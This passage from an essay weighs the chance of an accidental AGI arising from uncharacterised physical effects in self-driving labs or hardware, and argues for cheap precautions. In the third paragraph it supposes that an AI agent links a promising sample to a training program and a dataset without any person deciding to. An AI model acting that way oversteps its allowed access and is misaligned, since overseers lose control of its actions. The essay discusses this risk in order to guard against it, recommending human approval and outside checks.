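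Such laboratories are spreading. *Self-Building Labs* (2026) cites a 2025 project in which several robots made and improved perovskite nanocrystals, and *MatOS* (2026) cites a 2025 robotic platform that looked for new catalysts. The laboratory in *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (2026) makes solid materials that conduct ions, and its experiments have covered 19 metals. In November 2026, the University of Nottingham announced another for advanced materials (Attwood, 2026, *Nottingham develops self-driving laboratory for advanced materials discovery*). The same month, the Chinese outlet DeepTech深科技 (2026) described a "self-building" laboratory from the University of Toronto, where AI built a digital copy of it and completed a real chemistry experiment.

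These laboratories test more materials, so they could produce one with an uncharacterised effect sooner. They may also make the effect easier to miss. *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents* (Takahara, Nishio and colleagues, 2026) describes the program that chooses the experiments as usually a black box that reduces the measurements to a few scores. If a battery material scores well for conductivity, a strange dependence on its past inputs might never appear in the results.

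However, a laboratory that looks for better conductors selects only for conductivity. This affects the first condition in the table, which an uncharacterised effect already meets, but not the second. The laboratory would matter more if people asked it to find materials that compute, and an AI agent then connected a promising sample to a training program and a large dataset. The agent could supply the objective, the data and the outputs without any person deciding to combine them. Whether this would be an accident is debatable, since an intelligent agent would have planned it, but no human would have intended to create an AGI.

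The first observation of unknown physics might be two samples made from the same recipe that respond differently, or one sample whose response depends on what happened to it hours earlier. Contamination or a faulty sensor will explain most of these cases. Keeping the raw measurements as well as the scores would let somebody check later, as would sending part of any surprising sample to a second laboratory.

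Another useful precaution is to have AI agents write down their explanation of the results and test conditions they predict will fail, as Takahara and colleagues did. A person can then read the explanation and look for results that do not fit it. In 18 experiments on lithium cobalt oxide, a common battery material, the agents found that good crystals grew only between 650 and 690 °C.

Outside checks are already useful for reasons unrelated to AGI. In 2023 the A-Lab's researchers announced that it had made dozens of new materials, but later corrected their paper after other scientists questioned whether the materials were new. *Automated Materials Data and Knowledge Extraction* (2026) gives the total as 36 of 57 intended compounds. A wrong command to a physical laboratory can also damage equipment or put people at risk, according to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026). Requiring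 human approval before an agent connects new equipment or opens a network link would reduce both that danger and the much less likely danger of an accidental AGI.

### A confirmed speed-up on hard problems

A device that quickly solved problems computer scientists believe are hard for every computer would change the estimate more than any of these developments. It would suggest either an undiscovered physical law or a serious gap in their understanding, and it could make Levin search practical.

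Researchers should look at how a device's running time grows with the size of the problem, since a fast result on one small problem proves nothing. An ordinary computer that tries every possibility takes about a million times as long to find 60 unknown bits as to find 40. A device that took only twice as long would be extraordinary. Researchers should also measure the energy and precision it needs, because a machine can save time by using exponentially more of either.

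This warning sign is the easiest to verify. Another laboratory can generate random problems with known answers and send only the problems. An ordinary computer can then check the device's solutions in moments. Until someone has repeated this test on a second device, the owners of the original device could refrain from using it to search for programs or train AI.

If the result held up, people would have to decide which further experiments were acceptable. Kent recommends agreeing on the acceptable risk in advance and involving experts with no stake in the experiment. He argues that, to be consistent with official radiation policy, the risk of destroying humanity would have to be below about 10⁻¹⁵ a year. No argument about a new physical law could justify confidence that the risk was that low, but an agreed procedure would at least prevent the discoverers from choosing a standard after seeing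 the result.

### Would the effort be better spent elsewhere?

Companies are already building very capable AI on purpose. Some researchers think it will probably be disastrous, though others put the odds far lower. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that Yampolskiy has put the chance of catastrophe at 99% or more, but notes that there is no scientific way to determine the odds. In 2025 Tegmark put the chance that a highly advanced AI would threaten humanity at 90%, PC Gamer reported. He wants AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that people will lose control of such a system.

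Suppose, again only for illustration, that the risk from deliberately built AI is 1 in 20. The illustrative probability of an AGI that depends on an uncharacterised effect was 1 in 100,000, which is 5,000 times smaller, and the risk is lower still because such an AGI might be harmless. To be as useful as an hour spent on the deliberate case, an hour spent on the accidental one would have to remove a share of its risk more than 5,000 times as large. Neglected problems often have easy first steps, but these are unlikely to make up for a difference that large.

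Price's "big bang, low bar" principle seems to point the other way. Under this principle, the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before we can ignore it. The familiar objection, known as Pascal's mugging, is that anyone could then demand attention for a ridiculous danger by making it sound bad enough. Price answers that we should rely on the expertise of the people raising the concern, and that the claimed probabilities for AI are far from tiny. Neither reply helps much with unknown physics, because no comparable group of experts is warning about it and the probabilities do seem tiny.

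The opposing case is therefore convincing against a large research programme on accidental AGI, but much weaker against the precautions, because most of them cost little and are useful anyway. Testing a design on a second chip reveals manufacturing problems, and keeping raw measurements helps expose false discoveries. Even these precautions would become expensive if every laboratory had to apply them to every sample, so it makes sense to reserve them for devices that a search or training process is shaping, especially when the objective is broad.

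The probability estimate for unexplained computation can't be broken into many separate parts. Tests that reveal unexpected abilities in a deliberately built model would also reveal them in a model that a company trained to trade shares, if the company ran the tests.
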